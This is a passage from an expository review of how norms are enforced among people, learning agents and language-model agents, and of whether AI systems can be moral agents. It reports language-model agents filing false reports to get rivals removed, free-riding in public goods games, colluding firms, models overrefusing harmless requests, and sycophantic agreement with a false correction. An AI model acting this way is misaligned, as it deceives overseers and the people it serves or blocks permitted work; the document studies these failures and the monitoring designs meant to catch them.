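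Hadfield and Weingast use this to derive several features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. The rules must be general, because B won't support rules that protect only A. They must be stable, or the dealer could infer little about next year from a boycott this month. They must also be public and clear. Otherwise, if A keeps buying during a boycott, B can't tell whether A read the rules differently or had given up on them. Punishers therefore have a reason to say what they are punishing. *Punish and Voice*, a 2013 study that combined a laboratory experiment with simulated agents, compared punishment, messages and the two together, and found that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm.

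The model's main limitation is that each buyer is indispensable. In a reading room with fifty people, nobody would conclude from one reader's silence that the rule about phones had lapsed, so she could safely let others object, and the free-rider problem would return. Hadfield and Weingast's explanation is most convincing for small groups, or for traders who watch one another closely. It can't directly explain Fehr and Gächter's results, because the punishers in their experiments were anonymous and would never meet their partners again.

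### Practising on pointless rules

All these accounts assume that agents already know how to punish. A learning agent has to find out whom to punish and how, usually while the agents around it are also learning. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities studied this with agents that learn by trial and error.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put such agents in a simulated landscape where they foraged for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came only after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with what they had eaten. The researchers compared three conditions:

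- **No taboo.** Agents could eat anything without being punished.
- **A useful taboo.** Eating the poisonous berry left a mark that other agents could see, and they earned a reward for punishing a marked agent.
- **A useful taboo and a silly one.** Eating a certain harmless berry also left a mark and led to punishment.

The useful taboo helped because agents learn much more easily from a prompt punishment than from a slow poison. Surprisingly, adding the silly taboo helped further. With both taboos, agents learned more quickly and stably to punish offenders and avoid forbidden berries, and they did better overall in the middle stages of learning.

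In a version published in 2022, the researchers explained that the silly rule gave agents more practice at enforcement. If untrained agents eat both forbidden berries equally often, the extra taboo doubles the number of offenders they can practise punishing. Agents also have to learn to enforce a taboo before they learn to obey it, because an agent has little reason to avoid a forbidden berry until others reliably punish it for eating one. Similarly, in Axelrod's simulation, a greater temptation to break the norm helped to preserve it. The mechanisms differ, but in both cases having violations to punish helps sustain enforcement.

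The benefit came in the middle stages because, once agents have learned to enforce the useful rule, the silly one only keeps them from eating good berries. The experiment also leaves the second-order free-rider problem unsolved, because the researchers rewarded agents for punishing and decided in advance which acts left a mark. It shows how a group can learn to enforce a given set of rules, but not why the group would have those rules or why anyone would punish when doing so leaves them worse off.

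In 2019, Hadfield-Menell and two co-authors suggested another use for silly rules. A newcomer to a group needs to know whether its members enforce their rules, and can learn this more safely from a pointless rule about hats than from a rule about theft. If a library's readers glare at a man for wearing a hat indoors, the newcomer can guess that they would also object to worse behaviour. Library A sends the same kind of signal by joining a boycott.

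### Learning from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the fixed list of forbidden acts. Their agents had to learn what the group disapproved of while the group was still deciding.

An agent in this simulation can punish another by hitting it with a beam. An agent has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another agent is within range. If it fires, the program records disapproval, and if it doesn't, the program records approval. Each record includes who had the opportunity, who the potential target was, what the potential punisher could see, and whether it fired. Every agent receives all the records, but none can see the others' rewards or learned policies.

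Unlike ordinary learners, each agent has a classifier and a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. It trains the classifier on the public records to predict whether the group would disapprove of what it sees another agent doing. Agents change colour according to what they have recently done, so that others can judge them more easily. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to being able to scold a child with chocolate all over its face without having seen it steal the cookie.

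They tested these agents on two problems of collective action. In one, berries of several colours grow in a shared field and ripen faster when most of the field is the same colour. Agents have to take time away from eating to plant, and they have different favourite colours, so the group can fail because too few agents plant or because they plant different colours.

Suppose agents early in training happen to fire at blue planters slightly more often than at red ones. The classifiers learn this difference, and agents fire at blue planters more because they are motivated to punish with the group. The next batch of records shows a wider gap, and agents soon lose reward by planting blue. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect. Groups of these agents free-rode less, coordinated better and earned more per agent than groups of learners without the classifier and the motive.

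The same process explains why the norms are partly arbitrary. Small accidents at the beginning determine which colour the group settles on, and another colour might have served it better. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this a strength of the model, because human norms are also partly arbitrary.

Their agents don't solve the free-rider problem either, since the researchers built in the motive to punish. The design resembles Sripada and Stich's in that this motive is fixed while the content of the norms is learned. It shows that a built-in motive to punish, together with public information, can be enough for a group to create a useful norm that nobody wrote down.

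The program counts the absence of a sanction as approval, which would cause trouble outside a simulation. A reader who doesn't glare at a caller may not have noticed him, or may be afraid of him, but the program would still record that she approved of the call. The method from Cranefield and colleagues avoids this mistake because it allows for violations that nobody notices. A library robot should do something similar, and count silence as approval only if the person noticed the call and could easily have spoken up.

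Sanctions can also be ambiguous. A robot that stores every "shh" as disapproval will misinterpret a father soothing his baby. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of car horns, which drivers use both to rebuke one another and to warn of danger. They argue that context usually makes the meaning obvious, and that a horn may change how people drive even if they misunderstand it. But they assume in their formal model that everyone knows which events are sanctions.

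Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents do not rely on sanctions, and *NormGym* keeps public sanctions but tests language models. Leibo, who worked on both berry simulations, later helped develop the pattern-completion theory, which treats a sanction mainly as information.

### How enforcement fails

All of these mechanisms work the same way for good and bad norms. If enough agents punish an act, avoiding it becomes sensible whether the act is harmful, harmless or kind. Vinitsky and colleagues mention human norms that preserve inefficient economies or discriminate against whole classes of people.

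In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a community can sustain such a norm even if everyone in it is rational. Suppose a third library, C, also buys from the dealer, but a boycott by A and B is enough to deter cheating. A and B then don't need C's support, and the guild can adopt rules that protect only the two of them. Hadfield and Weingast imagine A and B as members of an elite and C as a peasant. The rules must be general only in the sense that they protect everyone whose help the community needs to punish offenders. If A and B needed C for the boycott to work, the rules would have to protect C too.

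Enforcement can also go wrong when offenders retaliate. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the groups broke up before an offender could take revenge. If the investor who spent 4 units on punishing a free rider had to face him again, and he spent 4 on punishing her at the same rate, each would lose 16 in all. She would end up with 8 and he with 28. The group's total would fall from 116 to 84, only 4 more than if nobody had invested.

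Punishment costs money even when no one retaliates. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that groups in these experiments often earn less when members can punish one another, although earnings tend to rise over time as cooperation improves and there is less to punish. In a 2008 experiment by Gächter and colleagues, groups that stayed together for 50 rounds cooperated more and earned more when they could punish. But Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the experiment limited the kinds of punishment people could use. The result is therefore weak evidence about offices and neighbourhoods, where people stay together just as long and have many ways to retaliate.

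Enforcement can also break down when too few people take part. If three investors split the 4-unit cost of punishing a free rider, each pays about 1.3 units. If one stops, the other two pay 2 each, and if another stops, the last pays all 4. Each person who drops out gives the others more reason to do the same. Learning from sanctions could make this worse. In a group of agents like those in Vinitsky and colleagues' simulation, every unpunished offence is publicly recorded as approval, so a few weeks without punishment might teach everyone that phone calls are fine.

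A library robot could help enforce a norm, since it can remind readers with almost no effort and an argument wouldn't deter it. But if readers come to leave all the objecting to the robot, they will get out of practice, and the norm may lapse whenever the robot is unavailable. The robot could also keep enforcing a rule long after the readers would have dropped it. Human enforcers get tired of defending a rule that nobody cares about any more, but a robot would have to detect that people had stopped caring.

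## Enforcement among language-model agents

The agents in the berry simulations had to learn from scratch what a punishment was. A language-model agent can read a norm in plain English, tell another agent that it has broken one, and send a complaint to whoever runs the system. This makes enforcement much easier to set up, but agents can also file false complaints.

### Norms that spread by conversation

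An early design, CRSEC, relies on talk alone. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, gave each agent its own norm database. Each entry contains the norm in words, an importance score from 1 to 100, and a label for whether it describes what people do or what they ought to do. Two switches show whether the norm is active and valid. The process has four parts:

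1. **Creation and representation.** A few agents, the "norm entrepreneurs", write norms that suit their own character descriptions.
2. **Spreading.** An agent that sees behaviour in conflict with its norms may start a conversation about it. The others extract possible norms from what they hear and observe.
3. **Evaluation.** An agent accepts a possible norm only if it matches its source, has the right label, and neither duplicates nor conflicts with a norm the agent already holds. From time to time the agent merges related norms into a more general one.
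4. **Compliance.** The program reminds the agent of its norms when it plans its day and again when it acts.

Ren and colleagues placed ten agents, three of them entrepreneurs, in a simulated café for two days and repeated this five times. By the end of the second day, all the agents had adopted and were following norms against smoking indoors and being noisy in public. One smoker, Carlos, put out his cigarette when another agent complained, then lit up again 12 minutes later. After a second agent objected, he stored the norm, and the next day he reminded another agent of it.

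Persuasion can therefore spread a norm among such agents, but this was an easy case. All three entrepreneurs favoured both norms, the underlying models' training data surely included them, and Carlos had no real craving to resist. The evaluation step may also cause trouble when norms change, because an agent rejects any new norm that conflicts with an old one. The importance scores are a poor measure of normative demand, since people who reviewed the agents' records found that most scores were between 80 and 100.

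Agents also object to one another outside such simulations, including on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced a norm. *MoltNet* (2026) found complaints in 30 of the 60 communities it examined, all of which had discussed a wave of automated spam without being overrun by it. But complaining takes an agent almost no effort, and CRSEC left heavier sanctions to future work.

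### Rules that someone could enforce

A CRSEC entry doesn't specify how anyone would establish that an agent broke the norm. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, built a system that writes rules with this information included. A rule has five parts, which for the library might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | All robots in the reading room |
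| Trigger | The library is open |
| Required and forbidden acts | Answer questions on the screen; make no sound above 45 decibels |
| Evidence | The room's sound log and the robots' position logs |
| Procedure | An exception for danger, a penalty, and an appeal to the head librarian |

A language model can easily write a rule that sounds sensible but nobody could apply. When asked for a rule about restaurant shifts, one model wrote one that relied on timestamps from an "attendance system" that didn't exist, although the restaurant did have logs of movements, check-ins and check-outs.

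To prevent this, the system first collects options for each part from templates, the available records and a language model's suggestions. It then tries 200 small changes to a combination of these options, favouring those that raise an internal score, and writes the rule in prose only at the end. A language model graded the rules for 88 test goals and gave them an average quality score of 81.0%, compared with 68.8% for rules that a model wrote directly.

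The system did less well on a separate automatic check of whether the records supported its rules. The check passed 51.1% of them, compared with 77.3% when the system ran without the language model's suggestions. A human audit of 48 tasks found a smaller gap, 75.0% with the suggestions and 81.3% without. The suggestions seem to make the rules read better but also make them slightly harder to enforce. A method adapted from CRSEC passed the automatic check 2.7% of the time.

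The system also depends on an accurate description of the workplace, and quality fell by 9.7 points when the description was wrong. The tests covered only the text of the rules, so they don't show whether agents would obey the rules or whether the appeals would correct mistakes.

### Paying to reward and punish

Somebody also has to be willing to enforce a rule. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language-model agents would do so, using a public goods game like the one Fehr and Gächter ran with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions, received 20 tokens, and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further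 tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the target 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

As in the human game, an agent profits from free riding unless others punish it. With all seven agents in one group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute everything gains about 15.4 tokens, but it would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token to punish it.

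The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They took the human figures from an earlier experiment. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
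| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model, including o3-mini, contributed less than every ordinary model. The written reasons from o1-mini included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Unlike people, all the models favoured rewards over punishments.

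It is less clear that reasoning itself was the cause. The reasoning models all came from OpenAI and may have differed from the others in many other ways. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning lowered them. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

That last run shows how much punishment can reduce earnings. With an average contribution of 12.6, the agents should have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round, including the tokens for sanctions, but they earned 37. Punishment presumably explains the difference, because each token spent on it destroys 4 in total. The agents would have had more, 40 tokens each, if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Anagnou and Salge describe a similar result from a game about giving, in which Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources,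 while Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher.

The findings also depend on the set-up. In another public goods game with punishment, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found no cooperation among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview agents until they could send messages, after which they coordinated perfectly. Anagnou and Salge point out that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompt called their game a public goods game, which a model probably recognises from its training. All the models they tested are now old, so the safest conclusion is that a capable model won't necessarily enforce a norm, or follow one, when it loses something by doing so.

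### When any report removes its target

Many platforms let members report violations to an authority instead of punishing one another. Reporting is cheap, so it largely avoids the free-rider problem, but it also makes false accusations cheap. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied the consequences in three competitive environments:

- **Marketing.** Agents write posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best.
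- **Chatbots.** Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- **Fishing.** Agents take fish from a shared lake. If they take too many, the stock collapses and nobody earns anything more.

The norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for fisheries. Half the agents in each group were compliant. Some of the noncompliant agents used a model with extra training on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the three environments. Others had instructions to win aggressively, in some cases with encouragement to misuse reports. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds.

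Under the first mechanism, any report permanently removed the agent it named. With the specially trained agents, the mechanism removed compliant agents nearly as fast as noncompliant ones in marketing and chatbots. The noncompliant agents had filed false reports against their competitors without being trained or told to.

In fishing, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, and the mechanism worked much better. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives in the environment, since a marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most when those who overfish are removed. The incentive to report honestly wasn't enough for agents with the aggressive prompt, which reported so indiscriminately that the fishing simulations collapsed within three rounds.

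### A reliability score for reporters

Ye and Steinhardt checked each report before acting on it, using a language model small enough to run often to compare the target's behavior in the last three rounds with the norms. This helped in all 12 combinations of environment and type of noncompliant agent. But an agent whose report failed the check faced no penalty and could file another in the next round.

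The researchers then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This punished an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of false reports, and in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random.

Their better mechanisms give each agent a reliability score ρ, which depends on its record of v valid and f invalid reports:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the mechanism adds its score to a running total of suspicion against the target. The small model checks the target only when that total reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough. If the check confirms a violation, the mechanism removes the target. After every check, the total returns to zero and the reporters' scores change. One invalid report lowers a new agent's score to 1/2, so its next report will not trigger a check without another report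 against the same target.

An agent could still keep a good score by mixing false reports with true ones. The final mechanism prevents this by making each invalid report more costly than the last:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The first invalid report now lowers a new agent's score to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. The table shows how many valid reports an agent needs in total to return to 2/3:

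| Invalid reports | Simple score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports could make 100 of them false under the simple score without ending below 2/3, but only 9 under the escalating score.

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each one removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than random removal. These are the results with the specially trained agents:

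| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove reporters who fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The best mechanism wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the first while catching the same share of violators. The escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is a sensible default for a designer who doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect. Removing failed reporters worked better when agents were explicitly encouraged to misuse reports, because they exposed themselves so often.

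Small differences in these scores don't mean much. With identical settings, the escalating score got 3.40 in marketing over four runs and 2.76 over eight. The results also depend on a second, larger language model, which was used to label the agents that had broken a norm. Its labels matched those of a more expensive model for 81% to 89% of agents, and it tended to miss violations, so some of the apparently wrongful removals may have been deserved.

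### Choices for a designer

Suppose robots from three companies work in the library and compete to answer readers' questions. The library has to decide who may report a noisy robot. If only rival robots can report it, the library will get many reports from robots that benefit from making them. The library could give less weight to reports against direct competitors, or sometimes require a randomly chosen robot to review another. Ye and Steinhardt suggest both measures but did not test them.

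The library might not need reports if it can measure violations itself. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated firms compete in markets where they could profit by quietly dividing up the products. A written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion. A program that monitored public market results and applied published penalties reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The library could similarly monitor noise in the reading room with a log of sound levels, but this would help less with a norm against misleading readers.

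The evidence a judge sees affects what it can get wrong. Ye and Steinhardt's small model saw what agents did but not their private reasoning, as a judge would on most real platforms. A library robot might raise its voice to warn someone about a shelf, so the judge would need to know about the shelf as well as the volume. An agent might also learn to write things that mislead the judge, a possibility Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge their experiments didn't cover.

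The escalating score acts gradually against unreliable reporters but removes a suspected violator after one confirmed report. Suppose a rival reports the same innocent robot in each of 15 rounds, every report is checked, and the judge wrongly confirms 5% of reports against innocent robots, with independent errors. The robot then has a 54% chance of removal. Requiring two confirmed reports would lower that chance to 17%. The first penalty could instead be a brief suspension or a limit on how often the robot may act, although a milder penalty deters less.

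A penalty should name the norm that the agent broke. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joined a group that refused to share its answers with anyone who broke a hidden norm, and never explained why. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but members also had three irrelevant habits. The newcomer's description of the norm included the symbol and all three habits. Similarly, a robot suspended without explanation might stop using its wheels when the problem was its loudspeaker.

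Some penalties will still be mistaken, and Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms had no way to reinstate a removed agent. A suspension leaves time for an appeal. The appeal should go to a different judge, preferably a person in serious cases, because the same model reading the same log is likely to repeat its mistake. If the appeal succeeds, the library should also correct the reliability scores. Otherwise, a robot whose truthful report the judge rejected would need six more valid reports to recover.

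## Whether such an agent is a moral agent

Suppose the library robot learns the local rules, notices when they apply, keeps them when nobody is watching, blames people fairly and apologises for its own noise. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it was a moral agent, meaning something that can act rightly or wrongly and can answer for what it does. A moral patient, by contrast, is a being whose interests matter morally. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

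### Right answers and right reasons

A language model can give the right answer for a bad reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) separates moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues argue that existing tests mostly measure performance, and that competence is probably the better guide to how a model will behave in untested cases.

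The first difficulty is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told the university news service UAB Reporter (2026) that models have in effect memorised experts' moral test questions and the commentary on them. Testers therefore need new cases, including some that resemble familiar ones closely enough to mislead a model. One of the group's examples is sperm donation within a family, which sounds like incest, although some of the usual reasons against incest don't apply. A model that condemns the donation for the reasons that don't apply has probably reacted to the resemblance.

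A second test varies one scenario in many ways, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. For the library robot, the starting case might be a visitor who asks which books another reader has borrowed. The robot should refuse. A tester could then make these changes:

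| Change | Should the robot still refuse? |
|---|---|
| It is Tuesday instead of Monday | Yes |
| The question offers "refuse" as the second option instead of the first | Yes |
| The visitor says that refusing is silly | Yes |
| The other reader has asked the robot to pass on the list | No |

A robot that tossed a coin for each of the five versions would get them all right only once in 32 attempts. But it might pass every time by refusing unless the word "asked" appeared near the word "list", so the tester also has to vary the wording.

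The third change in the table is a simple version of the pushback test, in which the tester disputes the model's answer. A model can fail by abandoning a good answer, or by reaching one only after the tester has supplied the evidence for it. It would also fail if it never changed its answer, since a competent agent should respond to a new and relevant fact. The tester therefore has to compare how the model responds to bare insistence with how it responds to real reasons.

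Models have failed simpler tests than these. May and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. The research newsletter *Minty's Week in AI* (Minty, 2026) describes work by Vera Demberg and colleagues in which models reversed their moral judgments when the experimenters renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "A" and "B", a change with no plausible moral relevance.

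The last difficulty the group raises is pluralism. Moral views vary between cultures and between fields such as medicine and law, so one answer key isn't enough for a model that people use worldwide. The group suggests an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. These tests would help establish which answers are acceptable in each culture, but testers would still have to check why a model gave them.

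### What newer tests have found

The evidence on language models has changed quickly. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticised earlier tests for using ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an unsigned review, the models in that study generally did better than non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people when they had to pick out the relevant facts from among irrelevant ones.

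That weakness seems to have largely disappeared, at least for written scenarios. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar describes a later test by the same research group with 1,000 generated cases. The researchers added irrelevant detail, surrounding chat transcripts or deliberate distractions to each case. Capable models picked out much the same moral features with and without these additions, but a very small model lost track of those features. Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy to separate the best models. The writer of a scenario has also already chosen which facts to include, whereas the models in *NormAct* had to find the facts in a picture. Without a reminder, those models followed the norm in only about a quarter of scenes.

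Some low scores are due more to the test than to the model. For a benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each case, and the best models met about 60% to 70% of them. Lazar and a colleague instead asked models to write the criteria themselves and scored the results against the philosophers' versions. The best score was 89%.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They gave models the premises of a philosophical argument and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. They scored answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model omits correct claims or adds wrong ones. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Much of the shortfall came from listing too many claims. When the researchers told the models how many premises to look for, for example, DeepSeek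 V4 Pro's score on those questions rose from 0.52 to 0.68. The original scores therefore probably understated what the models could do. But removing the source text barely lowered scores and often raised them, which suggests that the models were recalling well-known arguments. Even a high score, then, wouldn't have shown that they could apply a principle to a new case.

In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, although the size of the drop varied between models. This is mainly a reason not to use models as stand-ins for human participants, since a model could in principle disagree with people and be right.

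Coherence is harder to test because it concerns many judgments together. Lazar and colleagues built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the one before. A model had to choose between each statement and 30 unrelated alternatives, 20 times each. If it cares about the outcome, it should choose the statement more often as the outcome improves. The best models scored 70% to 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict text. Models were less coherent on subjects far from their later training. Lazar suspects that the character they acquire in that training doesn't carry over to such subjects, but has not yet tested this explanation.

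May thinks current systems are not morally competent but future ones might be. Lazar thinks current systems are closer to moral competence than most people believe, and probably better at moral reasoning than a typical person. They disagree partly about what counts as moral competence. Lazar distinguishes understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them. Most of the favourable results concern understanding, so an agent that can explain very well why it should respect a reader's privacy could still hand over the list.

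### Rules of dress and rules against harm

A norm store can hold many norms that have little to do with morality. The norm database in Sripada and Stich's model contains whatever a community demands, including rules about which foods to avoid and what to wear at a funeral. To enforce a dress code perfectly, a robot would need to detect violations, judge excuses and have some motivation to comply, but few people would call it a moral agent on that basis.

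The obvious remedy is to label some norms as moral. From the 1970s onwards, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed a way to tell which norms people treat as moral. They describe a violation to a child, such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school, and ask how serious it is and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school or country. Young children typically say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever it happened, because it hurts somebody, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the rules allowed it.

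This suggests some extra entries for the robot's store:

| Norm | Would it lapse if the library dropped it? | Does it hold elsewhere? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hats in the reading room | Yes | Not in general | Custom |
| Be quiet in the reading room | Mostly | In similar rooms | Readers need to concentrate |
| Warn people of danger | No | Yes | They could be hurt |

An agent can't fill in these entries from how strongly a community demands that a norm be followed. A community may insist on covered heads in a temple as strongly as it insists on honesty, so a robot that treated every strong demand as moral would mistake a dress convention for a moral rule. A library's rule about quiet is harder to classify. The library can permit talking on Friday evenings, which suggests that the rule is a convention, but someone who shouts on a Tuesday to ruin another reader's work has done more than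 break a convention.

Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich doubt that people divide norms neatly into moral and conventional ones. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), they and three colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence came from schoolyard harms. They tested cases involving adults, such as an officer who whips a sailor. Many participants judged whipping more acceptable in a story set centuries ago than in one set today, and their judgments of some other harms depended on whether an authority had allowed them. On Turiel's account, neither the date nor the authority should have mattered, because these acts cause obvious pain.

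The pattern also fails in the other direction. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reported in 1993 that many people in Brazil and the United States, particularly those of lower social status, thought some disgusting but harmless acts were wrong everywhere. Shaun Nichols later found that people treat disgusting breaches of table manners, such as spitting into a glass before drinking from it, much as they treat harmful acts.

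Critics can reply that the participants might have imagined hidden harms, or might have thought that a sailor long ago had accepted the risk of whipping. Even so, the results make it unwise to treat seriousness, independence of authority and universal scope as inseparable. A designer can store them separately, as in the table, without deciding which norms count as "moral". But a robot that learns all three from its neighbours' attitudes could still record a cruel custom as serious, universal and beyond anyone's authority to change.

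An agent therefore needs some way to question its norms. Lazar and two colleagues tested whether models could tell when a rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd. They wrote requests for harmless help in getting around such rules, and compared the models' responses with their responses to requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok also made little distinction, but mostly helped with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though every model sometimes defended rules that didn't deserve it. Lazar attributes this to the training that teaches models to obey their own rules, which seems to have also made them tend to enforce other people's.

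### Competence by degrees

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) and later papers, Malle and Scheutz treat moral competence as a set of capacities rather than look for a single line between moral agents and other agents. The capacities are: a system of norms, a vocabulary for talking about them, and the abilities to judge violations, to choose actions in light of the norms, and to explain, justify and apologise. Engineers can build each one to some degree, and a robot may need more of one than another. For example, a robot that shelves books alone at night has little need to apologise.

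People treat children this way too. Parents ask a six-year-old why she hit her brother even though she isn't yet a full moral agent. They expect more of her each year, and she learns partly from being expected to do better. The approach also gives engineers and assessors specific capacities to build and measure. On the path model of blame, an agent can be blamed only if it can understand norms and adjust to them, and both capacities are on the list.

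A list of capacities doesn't set a threshold for moral agency. A robot might have all five to a modest degree, like the six-year-old, or have four superbly and lack the ability to choose accordingly. Malle and Scheutz could answer that the threshold depends on the job, as it does for a driving licence. That is a sensible way to decide whether to let a robot work in a library, but it leaves open whether anyone would be right to resent the robot, rather than merely repair it, if it did something cruel.

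### Accountability through commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to explain what would make such an attitude appropriate. On this view, an AI system can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. A commitment is more than a tendency to comply. Someone committed to recycling may often forget, but accepts criticism for it and tries to do better. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs or intentions inside a model, so the test for commitment uses behaviour alone.

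Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal. A system has this capacity if it stays "resource-rational" when somebody changes its constraints, which usually requires it to change strategy. Constraints are any physical facts about the system that hold back its performance at the goal, such as hunger, a small memory or a misleading sentence in a model's prompt. A strategy is resource-rational if it serves the goal better than any other strategy available under those constraints.

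Suppose the library robot's goal is to answer visitors without disturbing anyone. While its screen works, its best strategy is to display text. If a tester disconnects the screen, a robot with the capacity might lead visitors to the entrance hall and talk there. If the tester then gives it a printer, it starts handing out maps. A robot that keeps gesturing at a blank screen, or starts talking in the reading room, has reached a limit of its commitment to the goal.

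These limits allow some comparisons of commitment. If robot A drops the norm only when its battery is low, while robot B drops it when its battery is low or when it is late, A is more strongly committed because its limits are a proper subset of B's. If robot C drops the norm only when its screen fails, the theory doesn't rank it against A. Fleig-Goldstein accepts such gaps, since there may be no fact about whether someone who eats meat only when starving is a more committed vegan than someone who eats it only to be polite.

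The theory can also distinguish a weak commitment from an exception. Two vegans eat meat on a desert island, but the first thinks it wrong and the second thinks survival is a legitimate exception. If training improved their self-control, the first might stop eating meat and the second wouldn't.

Language models already show limited commitments by this standard. When a user said that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-3 might agree and apologise, while GPT-4 kept to 6. The false correction was a new constraint, and GPT-4 coped with it. By contrast, some image generators asked for a room with no elephant have drawn an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drawn another. One such mistake shows little, but repeating it after every correction suggests that the system can't adjust.

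Having some commitment isn't enough for accountability. That depends on why the system fails, and Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes three kinds of cause with the example of a driver who misses a speed limit sign:

- **Excusable.** Another car was overtaking dangerously and took all the driver's attention. The driver did wrong but isn't to blame.
- **Forgivable.** The driver was upset about work. The driver deserves a ticket and keeps the licence.
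- **Competence-undermining.** The driver was drunk, and does the same thing twice more. The driver loses the licence and no longer counts as a competent agent on the road.

The line depends mainly on how far the agent could reasonably improve, which is hard to apply to software. A person improves through effort, but a robot may be unable to change its own weights even though engineers can retrain it overnight. If improvement by engineers counts, most of the robot's faults look forgivable, although the engineers seem the better target for criticism. If only self-improvement counts, a company could make its robot unaccountable by preventing it from learning. Fleig-Goldstein agrees that AI systems will need new classifications.

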